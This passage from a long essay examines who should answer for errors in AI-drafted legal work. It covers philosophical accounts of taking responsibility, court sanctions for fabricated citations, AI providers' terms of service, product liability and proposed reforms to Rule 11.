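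Kiener argues that the declaration adds something even though anyone who can easily give victims an explanation they badly need may already have a duty to do so. That general duty to help does not give the victims a claim against a particular person. Their need alone also cannot make an apology appropriate, because a genuine apology implies that the speaker is responsible.

In his later work, Kiener gives the declaration a smaller role. He holds that everyone who contributed to a harm they had a duty to guard against is answerable for it, whether or not they declare themselves responsible. Volunteering only removes the unfairness of singling one person out, because the volunteer has given others permission to question her.

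This later account fits Ana better, because she would owe the judge an explanation even if she had never said she took responsibility. A declaration would change more if it came from someone the judge could not otherwise identify, such as a colleague who wrote the AI agent's instructions.

### Regret, virtue and duty

Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own, also owes the child's parents something before he has declared anything. Williams used the example to describe agent-regret, the regret that people feel about harm they themselves caused. It differs from a bystander's sorrow and does not imply fault. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, quotes Williams's remark that there is "something special about his relation to this happening".

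Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, changes the example to two drivers who both neglected their brakes, which makes an accident 10% more likely. One of them kills a child. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident in the newspaper and books a brake check. Wolf accepts that they deserve equal blame. But most of us would be appalled if the first driver felt no worse than the second, and we would worry about the second if he had nightmares and couldn't drive for weeks. The first driver ought to feel bad enough to need reminding how much was bad luck, and his friends should remind him.

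Wolf notes that people in offices and laboratories sign off every day on things they ought to stop, and that this only occasionally goes wrong. Case A has this structure. If two lawyers file AI drafts unread and only one draft contains a false statement, both lawyers have been equally careless, but only one has to apologise to the judge and compensate the opponent.

Wolf concludes that there is a virtue we have no name for. *Being Moved*, a thesis on her work, describes it as a willingness to take responsibility for more than one is "rationally on the hook for". A driver who tells the parents that their child's death has nothing to do with him lacks this virtue, even if he drove perfectly.

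David Enoch (2012), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, argues that taking responsibility can be a duty. People are responsible for their own actions whether they accept it or not, while nobody today can take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves, because it is too remote from them. Between these cases is what Enoch calls the "penumbra" of a person's agency, which includes the actions of their young children and the uncontrolled consequences of what they do. A person is not responsible for these things by default but can become responsible by an act of will, and sometimes ought to.

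Enoch's account explains agent-regret without accepting moral luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), moral luck occurs when people can correctly judge someone morally for things that depend largely on factors beyond that person's control. For Enoch, the lorry driver's bad luck only gives him a new duty, as circumstances often do, without making him more blameworthy.

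Goetze thinks the duty can exist before a person chooses to accept it. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents should apologise and help clean up, and it would be strange if they only scolded the child. Goetze calls their relation to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. The parents helped to make the child who they are, so it is unclear where the parents' agency ends and the child's begins. The more central the relationship is to a person's identity, the stronger their reason to make amends, and a strong reason can amount to an obligation. Goetze applies this mainly to computing professionals, whose choices shape what their systems do.

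Entanglement also describes a brief drafted with an AI agent fairly well. Ana wrote the instructions, kept some of the agent's sentences and reworded others, and a month later she may not remember which ones were hers. If her agency is entangled with the draft in this way, she has reason to make amends for its errors even if she was careful. But she would have this reason even if she remembered exactly who wrote what, because filing the brief was entirely her own act.

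These accounts disagree about a blameless driver who says nothing. Goetze would say he already has reason to make amends. Enoch would say he is not yet responsible for the death, though he may be failing in a duty to take responsibility for it. Wolf's account implies a defect in his character. The disagreement matters little in practice for case B, because on all three accounts Ana should correct the brief and acknowledge her part in the error, and none implies that she deserves blame. A court can't order her to have a virtue, though it can order her to correct the brief and perhaps to pay.

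### When a rule or a supervisor compels it

Champagne and Tonkens insist that the person must accept responsibility freely. If somebody forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is. In case C, the supervisor gives Ana an hour and orders her to sign. If his order counts as force, he would be responsible for the brief in her place. Champagne and Tonkens would also let front-line soldiers record that they are using the robots unwillingly. But under Rule 11, Ana can't file the brief and add that she does not vouch for it, because she certifies it by presenting it.

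A condition attached to a job is different from an order given on the day, because nobody has to become a lawyer or contribute to Linux, and people can learn the rules before they decide. Kiener accepts that an organisation may make answerability a condition of certain positions. Answerability is a much lighter burden than blame or punishment, and it treats the person as someone who can give reasons for what she did. But freely choosing a profession does not mean agreeing to everything that happens later. Ana accepted a duty to check her briefs when she became a lawyer, but she did not agree that her supervisor could leave her too little time to do it.

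When a rule fixes the consequences of signing, the signer's private attitude hardly matters. A contributor who thinks the Linux rule is unfair is as bound by it as one who approves of it. Signers can still learn from the required statement what they are taking on, and it records their names, but it is weak evidence of their character.

Statements made after an error are also ambiguous. *Moral entanglement* (Goetze, 2021) distinguishes three senses of taking responsibility: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. A lawyer facing a sanction has a motive to accept fault. The Delaware local counsel who took responsibility for a brief he had received at the last minute was not fined, and if lawyers come to believe that saying this protects them, they will all say it. Judges would do better to reward lawyers who fulfil their obligations, for example by correcting the brief before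 anyone asks or offering to pay for the opponent's wasted time. This would also help Ana in case B, because she could do both without saying she had been careless.

### Accepting an error one doesn't know about

Champagne and Tonkens also require the person's consent to be informed. Their general knows only that the robots make their own decisions and that she therefore can't predict what they will do. Conscious ignorance of this kind does not release a person under § 4.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, so the general's agreement to answer for whatever the robots do would meet agency law's knowledge requirement, as Ana's signature would in case A.

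Kiener thinks the general knows too little, because she can't reasonably foresee what harm she might become liable for. That is a good objection to punishing her, but a weaker one to holding her answerable. A person needs to know hardly anything about an error in advance to become answerable for it, because she can work out an answer, such as "I read the decision and misunderstood it", after the error comes to light.

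To become financially liable by declaring herself responsible for AI output, a person should know what kind of risk she is taking and roughly how large it is. She doesn't need to foresee the particular error, just as an insurer doesn't need to know which ships will sink. A lawyer knows enough to accept the cost of an error if she knows that AI agents sometimes misstate court holdings and that such an error can cost an opponent several thousand dollars. Punishment also condemns the person, so it should require that she knew about the error in this particular brief or failed to make a check that would probably have revealed it.

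By this standard, Ana in case B could owe her opponent money without deserving a penalty. Section 4.06 and estoppel would lead to roughly the same result.

The case is harder when a man represents himself in court and has never heard that AI invents cases. He signs the same certification as a lawyer, but he doesn't know what kind of risk he is accepting. He can still explain where the citations came from and withdraw them. Unless somebody had warned him, his signature is a weak reason to make him pay. But his opponent has lost just as much as if a lawyer had filed the brief. If a court makes him pay anyway, it should base this on the opponent's loss and the man's failure to look up the cases, not on the claim that he agreed to the risk.

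### Full blame, partial credit

Champagne and Tonkens wanted the general to receive praise for the robots' good deeds as well as blame for their crimes. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who use AI models to produce text should not expect credit and blame in equal measure. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2023), co-authors Sven Nyholm and John Danaher say that users cannot take full credit for good results, but that it still seems right to hold them responsible for harmful uses or for carelessness in checking the text. This creates what they call an "achievement gap", in which people do useful work but get less satisfaction or recognition for it than they used to.

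The asymmetry arises because, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues explain, negligence can be enough for blame, whereas credit requires something like effort or talent. If Ana files the AI agent's draft unread, she has done nothing to earn the judge's admiration for its argument. But if the judge finds a false statement in it, she has been as careless as if she had filed a junior colleague's draft unread.

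Blame without matching credit is common outside AI too. We don't praise a driver for getting home without hitting anyone, but we blame one who hits somebody because he was looking at his phone. Meeting a basic standard seldom earns much praise, so it isn't odd for a rule to blame Ana for an unread brief but give her no credit for a good one. She can still earn credit for her own contribution, such as spotting a misstated holding or coming up with the idea the argument depends on.

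Champagne and Tonkens are therefore wrong to think that an agreement could transfer praise. If credit depends on effort or talent, Ana can't acquire it by declaring that the brief is hers, just as a student can't earn a good mark by putting his name on someone else's essay. The general may gain prestige or a higher salary from an agreement, but it can't make her deserve admiration for what the robots did. Goetze would let developers take some credit when their systems do good, much as parents do when their children behave well. That seems reasonable when the developers' own work shaped the system, but an adopter who only approved the result has a much weaker claim to credit.

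Public opinion only partly fits the asymmetry. In experiments published in December 2024, participants in the UK, the US, China and Singapore generally gave users more credit for beneficial output from a personalised AI model than from a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful output, except to some extent among Chinese participants. But British participants also blamed people more for using any AI model than for using none, although under the theory the standard for blame stays the same. If judges share that reaction, they may punish an AI-assisted error more harshly than an identical human one, even though courts say the duty is the same.

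It can also be unfair to demand full responsibility without granting full credit, though money and time matter more here than praise. Under the rule, adopters answer for errors and sometimes pay for them, so they should naturally get a share of what the AI agent saves in return for that risk. A lawyer with her own practice does, because she can take on more clients or go home earlier. She has little reason to complain if she must also pay for an error she could not reasonably have found. A junior lawyer in a large firm may get no share. If drafting becomes faster and the firm gives her three times as many briefs to sign for the same salary, the firm keeps the savings while she bears three times the risk.

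## Who else should answer for adopted AI output?

A junior lawyer who takes the blame for AI drafts that her firm told her to sign is close to what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when automated systems fail, the person nearest to the failure often absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

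Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot shut off and the pilots had to take over. One of the junior pilots raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and the plane stalled. He had spent most of his flying hours in planes where pilots mainly watch the automation. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The stall warning stopped once the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

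Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but argues that the rules make it hard to blame anyone else. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. She finds the same pattern in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early reports blamed the operators, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they misjudged, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

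Sometimes people other than the operator are also to blame for a machine's errors. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits were against its manufacturer. The machine had shown technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so they could not have known about the overdoses.

The full-responsibility rule resembles the rule for pilots, but a lawyer who chose her own software has far more control than a pilot in a failing plane. The Air France crew had less than four and a half minutes and had not designed the cockpit. Ana can usually take a day to read a brief, and she can refuse to file it. In case A, where she files it unread, nothing limited her control, so she is not a crumple zone. Case C fits Elish's description much better, because her supervisor decided how long she had and the firm may have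 chosen the software. The safety driver in the Uber crash was in a similar position. She should have watched the road, but Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

Courtroom errors also differ from Elish's cases in that the lawyers' disgrace has hardly protected the technology's reputation, because news reports about invented citations usually name ChatGPT. But judges have ordered lawyers, not OpenAI, to pay.

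### Firms and supervisors

Under Rule 11, a federal court must normally hold a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. An Illinois state court went further and made the firm Goldberg Segalla pay most of the sanctions in one case. The firm had defended the Chicago Housing Authority against two families whose children fell ill from lead paint. After the families won more than $32 million at trial, the firm filed a motion that cited a non-existent case from ChatGPT. It blamed one lawyer, Danielle Malaty, and dismissed her. According to the legal news site Above the Law (2025), the families' lawyers then checked the firm's earlier filings and found more false citations.

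In December 2025 Judge Thomas Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Larry Mason, who had signed the motion, to pay $10,000. The money went to the families' law firm, according to the radio station Cities 92.9. The judge did not sanction Malaty, who had reportedly admitted using ChatGPT without checking the result, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*.

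The firm's 83% share of the total makes sense. One false citation may be one person's lapse, but false citations in several filings suggest that nobody at the firm had a reliable way to catch them. Malaty's paying nothing is stranger, since the firm's fault did not reduce hers, but she had lost her job, which was probably a heavier penalty than Mason's. Courts can do only so much for junior staff, because a firm that a judge orders to pay can still dismiss whoever used the software.

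UIC Law Library describes another case in which the court publicly reprimanded both a lawyer and the firm and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 of the defendants' legal fees. Other judges did not penalize the firm, as in *Lexos* and in the San José case, where the firm had already taken steps to prevent another false citation. Firms seem to do better if they fix their procedures before a judge asks, but there are too few decisions to be sure.

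Firms may also argue that they prohibited AI. In a case on the New York State Courts website, a supervising lawyer told the judge that any use of AI by a former colleague would have violated the employee handbook, and that he had noticed nothing wrong in his own review. Such a ban should not count for much, because it takes almost no effort to write and a firm that assumes nobody uses AI has no reason to look for the errors AI makes. Proof from the supervisor that somebody had opened the cited cases would be much better evidence of care.

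Courts can also extend responsibility beyond the signer to the person who wrote the draft. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) describes a lawyer named Millan who filed a brief he had obtained from a freelance lawyer through the company LAWCLERK. Judge Martinez fined him $1,500 and ordered him to report himself to two state bars and the freelancer to the New York bar. The freelancer had not signed the brief but could still lose a licence over it. If an AI agent had written the brief, Millan would have had nobody to report, and the nearest equivalent to the freelancer would have been the company that built the agent.

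### Opposing lawyers

Some judges now expect the other side to catch false citations as well. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, decided in November 2025, a Minneapolis trial court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's fictitious citations. The court held that lawyers must do "a basic cite-check" of the cases the other side relies on, and complained that judges should not be the "last line of defense". It did not sanction the lawyer, because he had not cited any invented cases himself.

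ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that other courts have imposed consequences for failing in this duty. In *Noland*, the court also found the appeal frivolous, normally a good reason to make the losing side pay the winners' legal fees. It refused to award fees because the winners' lawyers apparently learned of the fabricated citations only when the court raised them.

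In a California case, Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, to share custody of a dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two invented cases. Torres's lawyer did not notice and cited the same cases in an order she drafted for the judge, who adopted it. Torres appealed, arguing that the order rested on fictitious law. In March 2026 the appeal court agreed, but held that he had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had submitted the citations without verifying them. Munoz's lawyer had meanwhile insisted that both cases were real and that failing to find them showed "incompetence", according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

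Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that it is a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate. He is right that they should not be fined, because a lawyer who has to answer a false brief is harmed by it. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), an appeal court struck a brief with fabricated quotations and refused a largely rewritten replacement, because the other side had already put work into responding to the first and would have had to start again.

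Torres's lawyer was a victim, but she also adopted the invented cases when she put them into her own draft order, so she owed the court the same check as the lawyer who first cited them. A lawyer who merely fails to notice a false citation hasn't adopted it. Adoption is a better dividing line than the one *Nuvola* suggests, and the court in that case respected it in practice by not sanctioning anyone for an oversight.

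There are still good reasons to encourage opponents to check. They want to find mistakes, whereas Ana hopes there are none. They also have to read the main cases anyway to answer her arguments. If Ana catches 70% of the misstated holdings in a draft and her opponent catches 70% of the rest, they catch 91% between them before the judge decides. An opponent who represents himself may not be able to check, and it would be harsh to blame him for that.

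Under the Illinois order, the lawyers who found the false citations received the $59,500, which gives opponents a reason to check citations without punishing those who miss something. The court in *Noland* also gave opponents a reason to check, but it did so by refusing fees, at the expense of clients who had to defend themselves against a frivolous appeal. It could have refused only the part of the fees that a citation check would have saved.

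### Clients

A judge who dismisses a case because of a false brief punishes the client, who usually had nothing to do with the brief. In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), the US Supreme Court upheld a dismissal caused by a lawyer's conduct, reasoning that the client had freely chosen the lawyer. A client can sue a careless lawyer for malpractice, so in money disputes the lawyer may eventually bear the loss.

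In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the client may have written the false material herself. Joanne Couvrette had sued her two brothers for $12 million and control of the family's winery in Oregon. Three briefs filed on her behalf contained 15 references to non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. When the brothers' lawyers pointed these out, her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, removed the false material and refiled the arguments without explaining what had happened, which Judge Mark Clarke called an attempted cover-up. In December 2025 Clarke dismissed her claims permanently. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, Brigandi had to pay about $15,000 in fines and $80,000 towards the brothers' legal fees, and his local counsel, Tim Murphy, had to pay another $14,000.

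NWSidebar reports that Clarke dismissed the claims partly because the evidence suggested that Couvrette had taken part. The brothers said she often represented herself in court and had probably used AI to draft the briefs. Neither she nor Brigandi answered this, and Clarke wrote that their silence "speaks volumes".

If she did write the briefs, it is fair that she lost more than her reputation. But her silence is weaker evidence of that than Clarke made it sound. A client normally answers a court through her lawyer, and Brigandi was facing sanctions himself. If he had used the AI, he had a strong reason to let the judge suspect her. Before a court ends a client's case over AI errors, it should ask the client directly, preferably when she has a different lawyer. Couvrette told OregonLive.com that she planned to appeal.

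Murphy's penalty also shows that a lawyer can be liable without adopting anything, because the duty he broke came from his role in the case. He told reporters that he did not write, review, sign or submit the briefs. He had argued in court that he did not know the local rules required him to review his colleague's filings, according to Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*.

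A client in a criminal case has more to lose, and money cannot repair the loss. Oscar Renee Sandoval is serving a life sentence in New Mexico for murdering the mother of his children. His lawyer on appeal, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and expected what he called "a bulletproof summary". According to the court's order, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the brief he filed described testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, two of them police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two decisions of the state's supreme court. Aarons admitted that he had not verified the brief and had not told Sandoval about the errors.

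A citation checker would not have found these witnesses, because no public database lists who testified at a trial. Somebody had to compare the brief with the transcript. If the court had relied on the brief, it might have judged Sandoval's conviction on evidence that no jury had heard.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him for discipline, but it did not dismiss the appeal. A public defender has taken it over, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. Letting the appeal continue is fairer to a client who was not at fault for his lawyer's conduct than a default judgment like the one in *Flycatcher*. But if Sandoval's appeal has merit, he will still have spent extra time in prison.

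False citations by a prosecutor create a different difficulty because the prosecutor's client is the public. In *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026) recounts that a Georgia assistant district attorney cited non-existent cases when she opposed a new trial for Hannah Payne, who had received a life sentence for murder. If a court punished the public by throwing out a sound conviction, much of the harm would fall on the victim's family. If it did nothing, the defendant would have to wonder whether invented law had kept her in prison. The sensible response is to penalise the prosecutor and have a judge decide the motion afresh.

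### AI companies' terms of service

Aarons had to answer a court's questions at a hearing. No judge required OpenAI to explain itself, and the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters. Kiener would count the developer among the many people answerable for such an error, but the contracts that users accept suggest otherwise.

Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers typically give users ownership of the output and make them responsible for its correctness. Anthropic's terms cap its liability at what the user paid or $100, whichever is more, which would cover little of a typical $3,000 sanction. Cursor and Replit also require users to compensate them for certain losses the users cause. OpenAI gives business customers some protection against claims over its output, but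 not if they ignored or switched off the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. This condition is reasonable because it protects customers who take precautions.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six consumer services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that none gave any assurance of accuracy. The researchers argue that such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, because users must answer for output from a model whose workings they can neither see nor control. This goes too far for court citations, since Ana can look up a case without understanding the model. The argument is much stronger when only the company knows where its product tends to fail. If the company's own tests show that the agent often overlooks later decisions that limit a holding, Ana cannot know to check for that error unless the company tells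 her.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, August 2026) compared such terms with what the companies behind coding tools tell customers about their products. It used 18 policy documents from seven providers and the product documentation for four tools. GitHub's product pages describe an autonomous agent that writes code, records the changes under its own name and proposes that the project accept them. The AI section of GitHub's terms for individual users contains neither "agent" nor "autonomous" and refers only to "output", which the user must review, test and validate before using it.

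The two descriptions are compatible, and GitHub's design supports its terms to some extent. The agent cannot approve or merge the changes it proposes, so a person normally has to adopt them. Three documents for GitHub's large business customers contain no such duty to check, but Farrag and Saber point out that other laws may impose one.

Cursor's position is harder to defend. Its terms make the user responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" its suggestions. Yet it also offers a feature in which AI rates the risk of proposed changes and approves those below a threshold the customer sets. These approvals look the same in the record as a person's. A customer can reasonably be responsible for choosing the threshold. But if the AI wrongly rates a dangerous change as safe, the customer has relied on Cursor's product for a judgement that the contract assigns to the customer.

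Farrag and Saber also found no documented record, in any of the tools, of whether the user had done the check that the terms require. An approval click, like Ana's signature, doesn't show that the person did the check. If she and the company later dispute who was careless, neither will have much evidence about what she read.

These contracts bind only the company and its customers. Ana's opponent never accepted the terms, so they cannot stop him from suing the company, but he would need a legal basis other than the contract.

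### What product liability covers

Product liability is the obvious way to hold an AI system's manufacturer responsible. It makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if nobody can prove that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers cannot use terms of service to exclude this liability. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

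People can claim compensation under the directive for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that they do not use professionally.

Suppose a doctor adopts a wrong diagnosis from a defective AI product and the patient is injured. The doctor's decision to adopt the diagnosis would not free the manufacturer from liability, so the patient could claim against both. To claim against the manufacturer, the patient would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but a court can presume either or both if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove.

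A lawyer's fine almost certainly falls outside the directive. Ana has lost money, but she has not been injured, and none of her property or data has been damaged. The directive's preamble gives pure economic loss as an example of harm that does not create liability by itself. American product liability law has a similar limit, and US courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

Letting Ana recover a fine from the software company would also defeat the judge's purpose in imposing it, which was to make her and other lawyers more careful. This objection does not apply to her opponent's wasted legal fees, because it makes no difference to him who pays them. But those fees are an economic loss too, so product liability does not help him either. Even a prisoner who lost an appeal because of invented testimony would struggle, since the directive's list does not include lost liberty.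 The prisoner might still sue for negligence, but would have to prove that the company was careless.

So product liability is most useful to people physically injured by adopted AI output, which helps explain why the Therac-25 lawsuits reached the manufacturer.

### Who has a reason to fix the software?

A company that bears none of the loss from its product's errors has little financial reason to prevent them. Suppose an AI company could spend $1 million on a fix that would prevent 1,000 errors, each costing somebody $5,000. The fix would save $5 million, so society would be $4 million better off. But if lawyers, clients and opponents bear the whole $5 million loss, the company would spend $1 million and save nothing.

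The company does not have to bear the whole loss for this to change. It gains from the fix if

company's share of the loss > cost of the fix ÷ loss prevented

which here is $1 million ÷ $5 million, or 20%. If the company had to pay a quarter of the loss, the fix would save it $1.25 million. Lawyers and others would still bear the remaining three quarters, so they would have a reason to check. If the company paid for everything, Ana could save herself two hours by filing the draft unread.

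One reply is that the full-responsibility rule already puts pressure on AI companies, through competition and reputation. Lawyers who have to answer for errors should be willing to pay more for a product that makes fewer of them. Suppose a fix would prevent an average of $50 of harm per lawyer, and the company could pay for it by charging each lawyer $10 more. If lawyers would otherwise bear that harm, the company can charge for the fix and keep its customers.

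The reply works better for errors that people are more likely to notice. If people notice half of the invented cases and the lawyer pays for those, the fix is worth $25 to her, and she should accept the higher price. If they notice only a tenth of misstated holdings, a fix for those is worth $5 to her, and she has no financial reason to pay $10 for it. The rest of the harm falls on opponents and clients who never learn of the error and did not choose the software.

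Lawyers also have to know which product is better. The best-known comparison of legal research tools covers products from 2024. More recent general tests show that some leading models guess far more often than others. But a customer may well prefer a model that guesses often, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, for its other abilities.

The share of ChatGPT's citations that were invented fell sharply up to GPT-4o, even though its users bore the sanctions, and then rose again with GPT-5.1. Competition rewards companies for products that customers like better overall, which usually, but not always, means fewer false citations.

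### Can anyone separate the human's part from the machine's?

To make AI companies pay a share, a legal system would have to decide how large that share should be. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that it often cannot do this by tracing who contributed what. They say modern AI systems have "fluid agency" because their behaviour is partly random, changes as the user interacts with them and adapts to the context. In their example, a research agent decides which sources to trust and how to structure a report, while its user decides what the report is for. They argue that after several rounds of this, nobody can reliably say which parts came from the person and which from the machine.

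Under one proposal, the law would treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when reasonable efforts cannot determine the origin of something. The human who directed the work would own the copyright. For harm, strict or no-fault liability for whole enterprises or sectors would replace the search for a cause.

Some AI-assisted writing fits this description. The lawyer in *Noland*, for example, did not notice the false quotations that ChatGPT had added to his drafts. But the problem is often practical rather than fundamental. If he had kept each version, he could have compared them and seen where the quotations first appeared. Mukherjee and Chang allow for this by limiting their rule to cases where reasonable record-keeping has failed.

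Who wrote a false sentence also matters less than they suggest. The judges in *Shayan v. Shakib* did not need to know. To divide the cost of an error fairly, a court would mainly want to know who could have prevented it. It could ask whether Ana opened the cited decision, whether her supervisor left her time to read it, whether the developer's own tests had revealed the weakness, and whether the agent gave a warning. These questions can have clear answers even if Ana and the agent rewrote the sentence so often that nobody can say whose it is.

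The claim that contributions are inseparable also does not settle who should pay for harm. Mukherjee and Chang use it to argue that the human should hold the copyright and an enterprise should bear the cost of harm. But one could accept the same claim and assign both the copyright and the cost to the human, roughly as the AI companies' terms do. The choice between these arrangements depends on other considerations, such as who gains from the software, who can afford the loss and who can make errors rarer.

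The proposal's effect also depends on what "enterprise" means. If it means the law firm, the proposal would protect a junior lawyer like Ana in case C, but not a lawyer who practises alone, because she is the enterprise. It would help her only if the developer contributed as well.

A no-fault scheme is most attractive for compensation. It could repay an opponent's wasted legal fees from contributions by lawyers, firms and AI companies, without anyone having to work out who wrote the false citation. It would not help decide whether Aarons should keep his licence, because that depends on what he did with the draft.

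## Which changes would make the rule work better?

A no-fault fund would change who pays for errors in adopted AI output, but not the duties of the person who signs. Other reforms change those duties, the penalty for breaching them, or what happens between the signature and the harm. The table applies the five tests for an accountability regime to seven such reforms.

| Change | Identifies someone? | Fair to them? | Fewer errors? | Repairs harm? | Reaches others? |
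|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider sanctions under Rule 11 | As now | Mostly | Probably some | Yes | As now |
| Fixed price per false citation | As now | Consistent, but ignores care | Unproven | No | No |
| Promise that authorities exist | As now | Yes for invented cases, doubtful for misstated ones | Probably some | No | No |
| Statement that AI was used | No | May prejudice judges | Little | No | No |
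| Automatic citation check at filing | As now | Yes | Yes, for invented cases | Prevents some | Yes, the court |
| Review before release | Adds a reviewer | Can overload the reviewer | Yes | Prevents some | Yes |
| Minimum conditions for review | Adds the manager | Yes | Probably | No | Yes |

### Rodriguez's amendments to Rule 11

Rodriguez, who concluded that sanctions had failed to deter lawyers, proposes four changes to Rule 11 and its official guidance:

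- Lawyers who use AI would have to take reasonable steps to confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and to review the AI's arguments for logic and merit.
- Judges would apply the same objective test whether they or an opponent raised the breach.
- The 21-day safe harbour would no longer cover non-existent authorities.
- Judges could make a lawyer pay the opponent's costs without waiting for the opponent's motion.

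The last change would probably do the most good. Under Rule 11, any payment that judges order on their own initiative is supposed to go to the court. The judge had raised the breach in each of the first 24 decisions that Rodriguez lists, so the rule gave the opponents no compensation. Some judges order it anyway. One in Michigan ordered a lawyer to pay the other side $1,485, preferring that the money go to whoever the false citations had hurt most directly. In a 2005 survey, 55% of federal judges thought Rule 11 should compensate people as well as deter misconduct.

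Fee awards also make checking more worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $600 check was worth paying for only if being caught would cost Ana more than $12,000. A $3,000 fine is well below that, but adding $10,000 in fees brings the total to $13,000.

Rodriguez illustrates the problem with the safe harbour through two imaginary lawyers, Hal and Hillary. Hillary discovers that Hal's brief cites invented cases and serves him with a motion for sanctions. If he withdraws the citations within 21 days, she cannot file the motion, and he can submit another brief in the same way. She could instead report the false citations in her reply, but she would lose the chance to recover her costs. Rodriguez would let her file the motion at once, with a sworn statement describing how she had searched for the cases. If Hal corrected the brief promptly, a judge could still reduce his penalty.

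The safe harbour is meant to let lawyers drop doubtful claims. That is a weak reason to protect an invented case, since there is nothing doubtful about one, but a better reason to protect a misstated holding. Rodriguez's proposal is inconsistent about misstated holdings. His draft rule removes the safe harbour only for "non-existent legal authorities", but his note on the draft also removes it for false quotations and other false representations of law. The draft's narrower exception is better. In case B, where Ana has checked carefully but missed one misstated holding, a warning and three weeks to correct it would fix the problem with little burden on anyone.

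His standard of inquiry would also treat Ana fairly in case B, because it requires reasonable steps, not perfect accuracy. It should apply to every lawyer, though, because someone who copies a citation from an old brief has the same reason to look it up.

### Oregon's price list

Rodriguez also found that judges punished similar conduct very differently. Oregon's Court of Appeals has tried to avoid this with a schedule of penalties. In December 2025, in *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2025) set the penalty at $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation or false statement of law. The lawyer owed $2,000 for two invented citations and one invented statement of law. Lagesen considered these amounts reasonable for what appeared to be a first offence. The lawyer had apologised but had not clearly explained how the errors happened.

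Fines under the formula add up quickly. In March 2026, the same court considered a brief with 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations, for which the fine would have been at least $16,500, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The court stopped counting and capped the fine at $10,000. ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases* reports that the presiding judge noted the lawyer's serious health problems. A federal judge used the formula to set the $15,500 fine in the Oregon winery case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, as NWSidebar reports.

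A tariff is predictable, and two lawyers with the same errors start from the same figure. But it counts errors and ignores how they happened. A lawyer who files an unread brief with one invented case owes $500. Ana could owe $1,000 in case B if her misstated holding counts as a false statement of law. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* reduces this risk by telling people who use AI to make sure that their paraphrases are "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says". A careful lawyer's subtle misreading might pass that test.

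It makes sense to penalize false statements of law more heavily than invented cases, because they are harder to detect. If opponents and judges notice half of the invented cases but only a tenth of the misstated holdings, and both do equal harm, the penalty for a misstated holding should be five times as large, whereas Oregon's is twice as large.

There is no good evidence yet on whether the tariff deters anyone. About six months after *Ringo*, the State of Oregon reported that its two appellate courts were seeing noticeably more filings with fabrications. AI use was probably growing too, so there might have been even more such filings without the tariff.

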